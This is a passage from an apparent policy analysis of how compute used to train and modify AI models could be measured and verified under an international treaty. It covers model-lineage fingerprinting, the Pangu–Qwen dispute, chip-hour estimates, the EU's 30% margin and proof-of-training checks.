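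Simpler comparisons of outputs are less reliable. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 250 fixed prompts to 32 models and compared each model's 20 most probable next words or word fragments. For five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 onto known bases, the true base ranked first once and second four times. Models that shared training data but no weights had an average similarity of 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their actual bases. An inspector who relied on these scores could accuse a company of building on another model when it had only used the same public data. The scores seem useful mainly for choosing which companies to inspect.

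### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group alleged that Huawei used upcycling, in which a developer copies an ordinary model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continues training.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out their evidence against Pangu in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. In each layer, they measured how widely the weights in four matrices spread around their average, which gave each model four curves from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers found a similar resemblance between Pangu and Qwen in other parts of the network.

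Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied the accusation within days. It said it had not made the model by further training another company's model, and pointed to its own innovations in the design, which it had tailored to Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged using some open-source code but said it had followed the licences. Reusing code would not copy another model's weights, although similar designs and training settings might conceivably produce similar curves.

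Later researchers disagree about how well the accusers' method works. Zeng and colleagues found that, when set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated model pairs, it caught 75% of related pairs but only 30% of those with heavy continued pre-training. Zhang and Goldstein report a detection rate of 99.2% at the same setting. Their benchmark, they note, lacks some of the harder cases, which may explain the gap.

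Neither figure shows whether Huawei copied Qwen. A match could still be genuine, because a low detection rate means only that the method misses real relationships. But the method reduces each matrix to a single number, so a coincidental match is more plausible than when researchers match thousands of individual units. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models "of unclear origin". The resemblance seems strong enough to justify an inspection, but not a finding of breach. Huawei could best answer the suspicion by providing checkpoints from the first days of training, because a model trained from scratch would not yet resemble Qwen.

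Both companies are Chinese, so the dispute would not have affected how compute is divided between states. If they had been in different countries, its effect would have depended on the rule used. Pangu activates about 16 billion parameters per token, and Huawei reported training it on 13 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba used roughly 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen2.5-14B. Under the inheritance rule, proof of copying would add this to Pangu's entry, raising it to about 2.75 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the added-compute rule, the entry would stay at 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, provided Huawei did train on 13 trillion tokens.

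### Estimating compute from the hardware

The formula based on parameters and tokens depends on the developer's account of its data. The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieved on average. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The Commission assumed that they achieved half of it:

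(370,000 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The result depends on U, which outsiders usually have to guess. If U were 40%, which is close to the speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second used in earlier examples, the same chip-hours would give 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP. An inspector also needs to know the number format, because an H100's peak speed is about twice as high for 8-bit operations as for 16-bit ones. Assuming the wrong format could make the estimate off by a factor of two.

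At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, Cursor's addition of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take 12.5 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for about 52 days. A data centre operator could hardly overlook a customer of that size. The $4,400 fine-tune of Zhipu's model took perhaps 2,200 chip-hours, which could go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary jobs.

### The 30% margin

The European Commission lets providers estimate compute by any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report and they document their assumptions. The margin allows for uncertainty, so it does not entitle a provider to subtract 30% from a figure it knows.

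The margin of error can hide whether a modification crosses a threshold. If a modifier of Kimi K2.5 reports adding 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a 30% margin means the true figure could be as high as 2.08 × 10^24, just over the EU's threshold of 2 × 10^24. The figure for the base model's compute may be wrong too. If both figures have a 30% margin, the true ratio of added to base compute can be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.86 times the reported ratio.

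| Reported added compute (FLOP) | Reported share of base | One-third test if only the added figure has a margin | One-third test if both figures do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^24 | 17% | Below | Below |
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 20% | Below | Unclear |
| 1.6 × 10^24 | 27% | Unclear | Unclear |
| 3 × 10^24 | 50% | Above | Unclear |
| 1.8 × 10^25 (Composer 2) | 300% | Above | Above |

With both margins, if the reported share is between about 18% and 62%, the true share could be above or below one third. A company that gets this wrong is missing some paperwork, but a state under a threshold rule could record nothing when it should have recorded 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

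An added-compute rule has no such jump, because a 30% error in the estimate changes the entry by 30%. That is still a large error for a national budget, since a state with a budget of 10^26 FLOP could exceed it by 3 × 10^25 FLOP while reporting figures within that margin. Negotiators should probably demand better accuracy from large data centres, which can measure their chips' use directly.

### Checking what a developer declares

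An inspector could compare a developer's declaration with several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Which weights the run began from | Earlier training, if the developer supplies a later checkpoint |
| Training records | The data, settings and number of steps | Runs that the developer left out |
| Chip logs | When the chips ran and how hard they worked | Which model they were training |

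The starting checkpoint is unusually easy to verify when the base model is open-weight. An inspector can download Kimi K2.5, for example, and compare its cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, with those of the checkpoint Cursor presents as its starting point. If Cursor had already trained that checkpoint for a month, the hashes would not match.

Computer scientists have proposed proof-of-training schemes to check the rest. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights as a checkpoint and records the data, settings and random choices used between checkpoints. It also gives the inspector hashes of these files, so that it can't rewrite them later. The inspector then picks some segments at random, repeats the training from one checkpoint, and checks that the result is close to the next. The two won't be identical, because chips round numbers slightly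 differently.

If a developer faked 5% of the segments, an inspector who repeated 60 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, assuming that every fake fails when repeated. In a run with a thousand segments, that means repeating 6% of the training. Repeating that share of Composer 2's training would take about 10^24 FLOP, so under a treaty with limits like the MIRI draft's, such checks would need an exemption or smaller samples.

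A successful check would show that the declared training leads from the declared base to the finished model, but not that the developer did nothing else. A company could secretly generate a million solutions to programming problems, select the best thousand, and declare only the short training run on those. Chip logs could reveal the undeclared computing. If a data centre's logs showed 15 million chip-hours for a customer whose records accounted for 12.5 million, the customer would have to explain the difference. Logs kept by the data centre would be better evidence than the developer's own, though a government that wanted to cheat could falsify both.

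The advance reports in the MIRI draft would give inspectors some of this evidence before a monitored run began. They would include the training code, which would normally identify the weights the run starts from. The draft doesn't count the base model's compute, but the starting weights still matter because a developer could gain a tenfold higher limit by passing off further training as the training of a new model. A lineage test on an early checkpoint could expose this.

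Scher and colleagues propose that monitors first establish whether chips are training models or only running them. For chips that owners try to hide, they list sources of evidence such as electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. These sources would help under any of the rules, because training records are no use if nobody knows the data centre exists.

### What each rule requires a state to prove

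The rules differ in how much of this evidence they need.

| Rule | Identity of the base | Base compute | Added compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added-compute rule | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| MIRI draft's limit on further training | Only whether there was a base | Not needed | Needed |
| Threshold rule | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Inheritance rule | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Under the added-compute rule, the modifying state can supply all the evidence from its own territory. A developer might still try to underreport the compute it added by attributing some of its own training to a foreign base model, but the hash of the published base model and the local chip logs would make that difficult.

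Under the inheritance rule, a developer has the opposite motive, to deny using a base model or to name a smaller one. Inspectors would need a lineage test to check a denial, and then a trustworthy figure for the compute used to train the base model. Nobody can reliably determine the number of training tokens from a model's weights, so the figure has to come from the releasing state, whose developer may have trained the model years earlier and kept poor records. If that state is outside the treaty, it doesn't have to answer inspectors' questions.

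The missing evidence would be tolerable for Composer 2, because a 30% error in Moonshot's 6 × 10^24 FLOP is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 8% of the model's cumulative total. For the $4,400 fine-tune of a model like Kimi K2.5, the same error would be about 600 times the compute the modifier added. Inspectors could examine every chip the modifier had used and still not know whether the entry was right.
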